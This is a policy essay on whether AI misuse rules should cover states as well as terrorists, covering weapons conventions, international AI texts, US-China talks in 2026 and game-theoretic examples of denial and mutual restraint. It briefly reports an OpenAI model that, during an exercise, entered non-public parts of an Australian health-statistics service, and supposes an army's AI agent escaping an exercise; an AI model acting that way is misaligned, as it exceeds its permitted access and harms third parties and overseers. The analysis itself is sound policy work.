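Deterrence justifies AI help with some weapons better than others. A country that limits its own nuclear designers or hackers while its rivals carry on may end up less safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) notes the view that arms control does little to restrain adversaries and too much to restrain American forces. That concern is reasonable for nuclear weapons and some cyber operations, but it can't justify AI help with a biological weapon, because members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to have one, even to answer an attack in kind. The usual exemptions for "defence" do not distinguish biological weapons from the other cases.

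The hardest defence to answer is the need for protective research. A vaccine team, for example, may need to know how a virus could escape the vaccine. A model that refused all such questions would make soldiers and civilians less safe. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions both allow protective research for the same reason.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a state's biological research is meant for defence or for weapons. The State Department says it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted health and biodefence work from prohibited work. In 2005, American officials implied that Russia might be abusing its right to biodefence (Arms Control Association, 2005). Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns of a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another and start an arms race. Rivalry over AI could make this worse, because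 leaders who distrust each other in one field tend to distrust each other in others.

Protective research needs permission to use dangerous knowledge, but it does not need an exemption from every rule. A civilian hospital that works with a deadly virus usually needs approval, secure rooms and a record of who has access. A military laboratory can meet similar conditions, and doing so may reassure neighbouring countries as well as its own government.

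There is also a legal objection to applying the rules to militaries, and it is strongest in Europe. The EU's AI Office is a market regulator with no mandate to run defence policy, and its staff may lack the clearances to read a weapons laboratory's files. A market regulator probably should not inspect an army, which is a reason to give the task to a defence ministry's inspectors, a parliamentary committee or a court. A national parliament could do this without any change to the EU treaties, but the exclusion does not require it to.

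### What a rule covering states could look like

A workable rule could start from promises that states have already made. It could forbid anyone, including a public body, to use an AI model for work that the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits. A government that complies with both conventions could accept this rule without giving up any lawful work or revealing secrets. The benefit would be mainly domestic, because an official or contractor asked to do forbidden work could point to a specific offence, and a developer would have firmer grounds for refusing a contract.

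Protective research would need a permit. Classifiers on government accounts would stay on by default, but a named official could order some turned off for a stated project and period. The agency would keep a sealed log of requests made under the permit, and reviewers with security clearance would read samples of it. These reviewers would not report to the laboratory's director. The public would see only totals, such as the number of permits in a year. The US government already publishes similar yearly totals for secret surveillance orders.

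The agency could also make the log hard to falsify. Each day it would run the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and give the string to an outside body such as a court. If the hash function is sound and the agency adds a random value to each file, the outside body can learn nothing useful about the contents from the string. If someone later changed even one line, a reviewer who ran the calculation again would get a different string. A matching string would not prove that the log was complete when the agency made it, so reviewers would also have to compare the log with the developer's own records of use.

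States have not agreed to ban cyberattacks, so a cyber rule would have to stop short of a ban. A legislature could require a legal review before an agency used an AI tool in an attack, and forbid attacks on targets that its government has already said it will spare, such as critical civilian infrastructure in peacetime. It could also require agencies to contain tools that spread by themselves, which can reach networks that nobody meant to attack. A modest rule on nuclear weapons would prohibit sharing a capable AI model with a state that has promised not to build them, but would not restrict the recognised nuclear powers' own design work.

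An army laboratory that trains its own model remains the difficult case. It has no outside developer whose records could expose a gap in its log, and a government running an illegal programme would not issue a permit for it. The Soviet Union hid its biological programme from the other members of the convention for years, and a domestic permit system would not have stopped it. The rule would work better in countries where courts, legislators and employees can challenge the armed forces. Those countries might fairly ask why they should go first, though for biological and chemical weapons they would give up only what they have already renounced.

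## What governments have agreed internationally about AI misuse

No group of governments has adopted a rule like that. Since 2023, governments have agreed on several texts about AI, most of them voluntary. When these texts discuss weapons, they tend to mention non-state actors. The duties they place on states usually don't cover defence. The United States and China have also held separate talks. American officials have presented these partly as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but the Chinese announcements don't mention that purpose.

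### Non-state actors in the G7 and Seoul texts

The G7 published its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023. The code asks developers to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as the ways AI can lower barriers to entry, "including for non-state actors", for developing, acquiring or using weapons. The word "including" makes non-state actors an example, so the wording would also cover a government without a weapons programme that used a model to start one. It would not cover a nuclear power that used a model to refine its warheads, because that country overcame the barriers to entry long ago.

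The code's passage on cyberattacks does not specify any type of attacker. It adds that offensive capabilities can have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". An intelligence agency could cite this wording to persuade a reluctant supplier. Endorsing the code is voluntary and open to public bodies as well as companies, so a military laboratory could adopt it.

In Seoul on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU warned of severe risks from models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The warning does not cover a model that gives the same help to a defence ministry, and it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, but the ministers did not present it as a complete list of severe risks. They also stressed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical and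 Biological Weapons Conventions, which resembles the reasoning in Recital 24 of the EU AI Act.

At the same summit, 16 AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They said trusted bodies would have input, including their home governments "as appropriate". Consulting home governments has the same weakness as the American draft guidelines' advice to consult US agencies, since a government is unlikely to identify its own weapons programme as a danger.

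China did not sign the ministers' statement. The phrase about non-state actors is unlikely to have been the reason, since China's own Global AI Governance Initiative had named terrorists and organised criminals seven months earlier. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, as did the United States, the EU and more than two dozen other countries. The declaration expresses concern about "potential intentional misuse" of the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not specify who might misuse them, so its wording includes governments, but it imposes no obligations.

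### A treaty and UN resolutions that leave out defence

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the G7 code, the convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. Its obligations apply first to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them, and each party has some choice over how to deal with other companies. The convention was therefore written with states in mind from the start, unlike many provisions on weapons misuse.

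Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. The Council's founding statute of 1949 keeps defence out of its work, so the negotiators had little choice. The same article lets parties leave out activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act has no such condition. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it has no clause on CBRN weapons, so removing the defence exclusion would not by itself make it a weapons rule.

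The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, an American one in March and a Chinese one in July. Both passed without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's. In the American resolution, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Few international texts on AI address governments' own use of it so directly. However, both resolutions cover only the non-military domain, so this call does not apply to armed forces.

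In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. It again limited the work to non-military matters, so the panel can examine whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, but not how an army uses the same model. It is less clear whether the panel can study civilian intelligence agencies. The EU AI Act excludes national security as well as defence, but the UN limit excludes only military matters, so a panel member could argue that it allows the panel to study espionage by a civilian service.

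Governments discuss military AI in other UN resolutions and conferences, and they probably would not have agreed by consensus to a panel that could examine armies. But because the panel cannot examine armies, it cannot compare how much a model helps a state with how much it helps an amateur, which is the comparison most needed to decide whom the rules should cover.

| Text | United States | China | EU |
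|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Joined | Not a member of the G7 | Joined |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed, under President Biden | Did not sign | Signed |
| Two UN resolutions, 2024 | Proposed the first, co-sponsored the second | Proposed the second, co-sponsored the first | Has no vote, though its member states do |
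| UN scientific panel, 2025 | Let it pass without a vote, then voted against appointing the members in 2026 | Supported it | Has no vote, though its member states do |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. They issued no joint statement. In the American account, the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). In the Chinese account, which did not mention these concerns, China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and supported the UN as the main forum for AI governance.

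In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments' accounts agreed on this point. The statement is a small example of mutual restraint, in which each power accepts limits on its own use of a technology as well as the other's. The United States gave up little, because it had already adopted the same policy for its own forces in 2022, and neither side offered a way to verify the other's compliance.

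The talks then stopped. A newsletter on AI safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes a two-year freeze in which the governments did not formally discuss AI risks.

### Beijing, May 2026

During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. Bessent's department was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their systems. The timing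 and his financial role help to explain why he emphasised nonstate actors rather than armies.

China's foreign ministry announced less than the American side did. According to the newsletter, it described a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to establish a dialogue between the governments, but gave no details of scope or content. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and for checking the brakes before setting off, which could apply to almost any risk. The description of the agreement as a protocol against non-state actors therefore came from the American side. China may have agreed with it, since its own guidance warns developers about terrorists, but it had not publicly accepted that the talks were about non-state actors.

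The two sides also differed over who would write the practices. Bessent told CNBC that there would probably be no discussions if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote the same day that China would not accept a passive role in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai was not speaking for the government, but Chinese officials seem unlikely to accept Bessent's version either.

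Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side and He Lifeng, the vice-premier for economic affairs, led the Chinese side, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent called the talks successful, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

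China's commerce ministry was more reserved. Its spokesman listed several points the two sides had reached consensus on or discussed, all economic, such as tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the spokesman adds only that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, without describing its content.

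A treasury secretary and a vice-premier for the economy can agree on how to protect banks, but neither commands soldiers or spies. If the governments had wanted to limit what their intelligence services do with AI, they would have needed to send other negotiators. In Geneva, the Americans had sent officials from the White House and the State Department who deal with security.

President Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes two results: a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two things, but called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua continued to use "artificial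 intelligence".

Neither Xinhua's report nor Berkowitz's account of the White House fact sheet mentions non-state actors, which had come up in May. A dialogue about "risks and benefits" could cover misuse by states as easily as misuse by terrorists, or it could cover neither. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

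China and the US dealt with their armed forces separately from the AI channel. China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the ministry's one-page statement light on detail. It lists the memorandum apart from the AI channel and does not link it to AI.

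### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the Americans hoped to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither subject. As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date for the round of talks.

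Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varies between the two quotations in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the first, he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then rules out autonomous AI only for "major military actions". In the second, he refers to a "major military operation". The narrower wording might not cover a single drone strike or a break-in at a foreign ministry, even though either would be a military decision if soldiers carried it out.

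The Chinese account does not report such an agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's announcement, but it is a general appeal by one president and does not mention armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

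If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other military action, which would be real progress. It would still do nothing about weapons misuse, because a human is involved in the decision when a military chemist asks a model for a new nerve agent or an officer approves an AI-planned attack on a power station.

Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia also issued a declaration in Shenzhen promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. It has no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

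It is doubtful whether the AI round planned for November took place. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described it as due that month, in a caption to Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting or any result from one. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November round. They may also have met without publicity, or the round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

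### Who would staff the incident channel, and what would trigger an alert

Neither government has published an answer to either question. Bessent said each side should be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what the recipient should do next. In September, Berkowitz had found the same uncertainty about incidents and notifications.

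A recent accident shows why the threshold for reporting incidents matters. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, officials in Beijing might have taken this for an American intrusion. Notifying them quickly could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding, but it is unclear from the terms made public so far whether the incident would have been serious enough to report.

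Christopher LaRoche also warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Brookings scholar Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to hinder them.

Bessent's description fits accidents best. It could also cover crime, such as a gang using an American model to attack Chinese hospitals, if the US government learned of it first. Both governments would have reason to share that kind of warning. But no intelligence service will use the channel to announce that it has used AI to break into the other country's networks. If its operation were discovered, a government could even use the channel to send a belated alert calling it an accident. To guard against this, the two governments would have to agree on what evidence each alert should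 include, such as records of the instructions given to the model.

The governments have not said whether the AI channel or the military channel would carry a warning if an army's AI agent escaped from an exercise and damaged a foreign network. Either could apply, because the incident would involve both a country's AI model and its armed forces.

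## Whether the great powers share a concern about misuse

Writers in the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest AI models, often say that the two countries share a concern about AI misuse, though their governments have agreed on little. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue, Kyle Chan finds a "shared national interest" in preventing AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors. Zheng Lefeng replies that the two countries' threat perceptions are "highly overlapping". In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), an American participant in the same dialogue says that "mutual anxiety" about AI's effect on national security seems to unite them. But the danger this speaker then describes is an unintended conflict between the two countries, which could start without an attack by a non-state actor.

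### What the claim could mean

The claim that the two governments share a concern about misuse could mean that they name the same dangers, that they fear the same third parties, or that each accepts limits on its own conduct. Excluding states from the rules affects these readings very differently.

Excluding state and military actors from the rules hardly affects the claim that the great powers name the same dangers. China's 2024 guidance closely followed President Biden's executive order on weapons of mass destruction, and both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi urged countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use" of AI. The claim is probably true, but it is weak evidence of a shared concern, since two armies facing each other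 across a border would both list artillery as a danger.

The claim that the great powers fear the same third parties is partly true. The chair's statement at the Shanghai conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had described the American aim in similar terms in May. The overlap is clearest for a terrorist group with a contagious pathogen, since an epidemic that began in China or the United States would soon reach the other. It is less clear for other groups, partly because the governments define terrorism and extremism differently. A government may also use a group that its rivals fear, as Russian intelligence used the cybercrime group Evil Corp. Similarly, Chinese ministries were customers of i-Soon, a company whose staff American prosecutors regard as criminals.

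Rules that leave states out don't support the claim that each power accepts limits on itself. If neither government's text covers its own weapons laboratories, similar wording in the two texts is not evidence of what either would give up. The omission doesn't mean that they would refuse limits, since governments usually settle limits on their own weapons in treaties, and both countries have renounced biological and chemical weapons that way. Beyond those treaties, there is little evidence that either accepts such limits. The understandings on human control from Lima and, by Bessent's account, Shenzhen put a human in charge of a weapon but don't require either country to give it up.

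### From the same words to a common interest

People who find hope in the overlap between American and Chinese rules usually argue that naming the same hazards shows a common interest, and that a common interest supports cooperation.

The premise that the great powers are concerned about the same hazards is broadly true. Their matching lists would be more convincing evidence if the two governments had reached them separately, but one probably borrowed from the other. China's own addition of terrorists and extremists in 2025 is better evidence.

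The argument is weakest where it moves from hazards to interests. Two governments have a common interest when both would prefer the same change in the world. Fewer AI-assisted cyberattacks is not a common interest if each government mainly has the other's attacks in mind, and there is good evidence that they do. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls China's advanced AI systems "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, expects in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese AI-enabled cyberattacks, together with military and intelligence operations, may soon be the largest such threat.

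China has its own reasons for suspicion. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), Imran Khalid cites a June TechCrunch report that the NSA was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working at the agency. Khalid points out that Beijing sees such reports too. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database also listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

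The great powers clearly share an interest in preventing terrorist attacks with pathogens and some cyberattacks by gangs. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who argue that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects comparable to those of the COVID pandemic. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to help stop a criminal group from carrying out such an attack. Whether the powers share an interest thus depends on who the attacker is, which many of the most broadly worded texts do not specify.

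A common interest also does not automatically lead to cooperation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the difficulty of cooperating to fragmented bureaucracies as well as distrust. Without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, an endorsement by two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process". Even with capable agencies, cooperation depends on what each side would have to give up.

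### A worked example with two powers

Suppose two powers can each keep a dangerous capability from terrorists, for instance by requiring classifiers on the models their companies host. A power that acts loses 2 units but prevents 4 units of expected harm to itself and 3 to the other power. With these invented numbers, we can work out what each side would do.

If the other power acts, a power gets 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 by also acting and 3 by doing nothing. If the other does nothing, acting yields 4 − 2 = 2 and doing nothing yields 0. Acting is better by 2 in both cases, so each power acts without any promise from the other.

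Mutual restraint is different. Suppose each power has a unit that uses AI to break into the other's electricity grid. Disbanding a unit leaves its owner worse off by 3 and the other power better off by 4. If both disband, each gains 4 − 3 = 1, compared with 0 if neither does. But a power that keeps its unit while the other disbands gains 4, and a power that disbands alone loses 3. Each power does better by keeping its unit whatever the other does, so both keep theirs, even though an enforceable deal to disband would leave both better off.

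The burden of denial could rise from 2 to 5 if classifiers were not enough and each power had to stop its companies from publishing the weights of their best models.

| Case | Both act | Only one acts | Neither acts | Likely result without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial at a cost of 2 | 5 each | 2 for the one that acts, 3 for the other | 0 each | Both act |
| Mutual restraint at a cost of 3 | 1 each | −3 for the one that acts, 4 for the other | 0 each | Neither acts |
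| Denial at a cost of 5 | 2 each | −1 for the one that acts, 3 for the other | 0 each | Neither acts |

A power will act alone to keep capabilities from terrorists if the cost is below its own gain of 4, and both powers will benefit from acting together if the cost is below their combined gain of 7. Between 4 and 7 they need a bargain, even though they fear exactly the same people. At a cost of 5, then, keeping capabilities from terrorists has the same structure as disarmament.

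The higher figure is realistic for open weights. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models are open, because Chinese companies want them built into other people's technology at home and abroad. Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise credits open models with "geostrategic value". Restricting open models would mean both governments giving up an industrial strategy, a much larger sacrifice than putting a filter on a chatbot.

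Even when denial takes little effort, it can fail if terrorists have a choice of models. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive system in either country. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make bioweapons. Suppose that, because terrorists can switch models, a power acting alone gains only 1 and its rival gains nothing. If the burden of acting is 2, a power now loses 1 by acting alone but still ends up with 5 if both act. Neither has a reason to cheat once the other is acting, so each only needs to be confident that the other will act. Exchanging information could provide that confidence.

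Enforcement matters more for the deals in the table's last two rows. Suppose the situation repeats every year, each side values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, and a deal collapses for good once someone discovers cheating. Keeping the restraint deal forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A cheat collects 4, then 3.6, then 3.24, and the total passes 10 in the third year, so cheating is worth more than honesty if it can stay hidden for three years. In the costly denial deal, honesty is worth 20 and a cheat collects 3 in the first year, so cheating would have to stay hidden for eleven years to be worth more.

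A breach of a deal to restrict open models would be obvious at once, because a company can't secretly publish a model's weights for everyone to download. A government could hide a hacking unit for much longer. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, observes that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical features that make other weapons easier to monitor. A deal to keep AI weapons from others might therefore hold where a deal to limit governments' own use of them would not, though a government would still have to want such a deal enough to upset its own AI industry.

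### What the two governments should attempt

The commentators disagree mainly about how much to ask for. Matt Sheehan asks for little in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. Officials and experts would share information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover novel pathogens. Some of that knowledge could also help someone build the capability, so Sheehan suggests as a rough rule that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

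Sheehan does not think Americans could simply believe Chinese officials who said they were testing for a risk, but says a long technical conversation would often reveal whether the officials had thought seriously about it. Sheehan also rules out trading chips for safety, and would walk away if such a trade were all China wanted.

MacCarthy and Schonander want government specialists to meet regularly on a short list of problems, including models that make it easier to create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The meetings would not cover export controls, limits on open models or Chinese access to American models. They treat the 2024 nuclear statement as a template for any later understanding, because each president had already decided on the policy and negotiated only the announcement.

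This plan is sensible for denial measures that are easy to take, and for cases where each side needs to know that the other is acting. By design it does nothing about mutual restraint, because each side does only what it would have done alone. Such a dialogue could run well for years while both sides' intelligence services kept using AI to break into each other's networks.

The industry analyst Paul Triolo would go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal that the two governments agree on "red lines" for hacking with AI, model theft, biosecurity and military escalation by autonomous systems, as well as for use by third parties. Most of these are things that states do. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the proposal is more than anyone can reasonably hope for at this stage, and that red lines should wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

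Xiao Qian's position is close to Triolo's. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, then suggests that the governments identify protected kinds of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Criminals will ignore such a list, so it could only change the behaviour of the governments that wrote it. Although Xiao presents the proposal as a response to non-state misuse, it would in practice be a modest form of mutual restraint. This may be the most promising way to extend the rules to states, because officials could start on it without admitting what their own services do. Khalid also wants the two countries to agree on which civilian infrastructure is off limits.

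An earlier deal on state hacking sets a mixed precedent. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported the following year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, though the decline had begun before the promise. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. It had never covered ordinary espionage, which both governments wanted to continue.

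McGuire wants an eventual agreement with real limits but thinks pressure has to come first. McGuire agrees that a terrorist's AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. But in McGuire's view, China's government worries more about falling behind and would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it has long distrusted. McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States and argues that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then see American AI as a serious danger and accept limits on itself in return for modest limits on the United States, and American models would be good enough to catch China cheating.

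MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as a negotiation over such limits. That is a little unfair, since McGuire advised Trump not to seek an agreement in Beijing, only to create the conditions for one later. The worked example shows a more serious problem. A larger American lead would increase what China gains from American restraint, so China would want a deal more, but it would also reduce what the United States gains from Chinese restraint. Once that gain fell below the 3 units it loses by restraining itself, the United States would have no reason to sign. Nuclear arms control fits this pattern. The United States was far ahead in the late 1940s and got no agreement, and the first caps on long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up.

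Chinese scholars mostly reject pressure as a starting point. Cai Cuihong, as summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, argues that the more each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. Cai wants reciprocal exchange on matters such as incident reports and model evaluations, limited to high-risk subjects and open to developing countries. Cai also warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. Opposition on the Chinese side therefore also rules out denying access to AI through such restrictions.

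Sun Chenghao would build on the nuclear statement by first bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and then working out detailed rules for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Sun also lists terrorist misuse among the non-military subjects. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun adds that the governments should name responsible departments and decide which incidents require notification. Xiao complains that the Chinese government had not published a clear agenda before the talks began in September.

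Not everyone agrees that non-state misuse is the easiest place to start. CNAS (2026) argues that military AI is "the most tractable issue", because both governments want strategic stability and fear an escalation that neither intended. This argument addresses states directly, but the shared fear is of accidents and doesn't extend to operations that go as their commanders planned. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* proposes that the two governments discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models. That would be mutual restraint, but it would limit what companies build rather than what armies do with it. Trump has also rejected calls to slow down, according to German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

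Other Americans doubt that talks are worth much. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that the dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, accepts talks and voluntary norms but opposes any binding agreement. It cites Japan, which left the naval treaty system in 1934 after other countries had spent years designing their fleets around its limits, and the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme.

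The naval case shows the risk of restraint that one side can abandon. The biological case shows how badly an unverified treaty can fail, but it is less clear that complying put the United States at a disadvantage. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the country could deter attacks without them. Neither case counts against denying others access where each country would do so anyway.

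Some supporters of talks give reasons that could alarm the other side. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argues in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that dialogue shows Washington what China is doing. Chu says refusing to talk would leave the United States unable to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". An official in Beijing who read this would probably send diplomats rather than engineers. China did roughly that in 2024, according to McGuire and to MacCarthy and Schonander, who both blame the mismatch between the delegations for the lack of progress in Geneva.

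### How an American lead could look from Beijing

McGuire expects a growing American lead to make China more willing to negotiate. Nathan Paxton, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how the same lead could make China more afraid of American biological weapons, even if the United States had none.

Biological tools reveal little about intent, so a foreign observer has to guess a state's plans from its wider strategy. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival's ambiguous actions. American politicians and executives are calling for the United States to keep its lead in AI and shut China out, and prominent people say the technology might end humanity. China could reasonably see its exclusion from such a technology as a threat, and might then revise its judgement of what American biologists are doing with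 AI.

Under the security dilemma, each government would then be responding to a danger that its own precautions had helped to create. China might expand its biodefence research as a precaution. American analysts, who are already suspicious of a Chinese military institute's work on toxins, might mistake the expansion for an offensive programme and recommend more research at home.

The exclusion of states makes this circle harder to break. A Chinese analyst looking for American AI rules that restrain the country's weapons laboratories would find exemptions for national security systems and, in California and New York, for lawful federal activity. American law and the Biological Weapons Convention do forbid biological weapons, but without inspectors the analyst cannot confirm that the laboratories comply. An American analyst reading the Chinese rules would have the same trouble. Secret safeguards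 may prevent misuse, but they cannot reassure a rival, and Paxton suggests that China's judgement would depend partly on whether the United States had comprehensive safeguards that China could see.

This is still a hypothesis. Paxton presents no evidence that China has changed its view of American biological research because of AI. The circle might also never start, since biological weapons are, as Paxton notes, unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons. The argument is more useful as a warning that denying AI to China may slow its military but could also make China a less trusting rival in the one field where the two countries' interests overlap most.

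### The nuclear precedent

The best reply to these doubts is that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping enormous arsenals of their own. Leaving states out of AI rules therefore need not prevent the United States and China from keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has argued for an AI safety agreement on the US-Soviet pattern, according to The Wire China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* raises the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model.

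The reply is right about the main point. Ireland proposed measures against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, but progress was slow until the superpowers found a shared interest. The Soviet Union was determined to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, and the United States expected each new nuclear power to make war more likely. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical draft treaties. Neither had to trust the other's intentions or give up a warhead. Their cooperation resembled the denial in the worked example, which also required little sacrifice.

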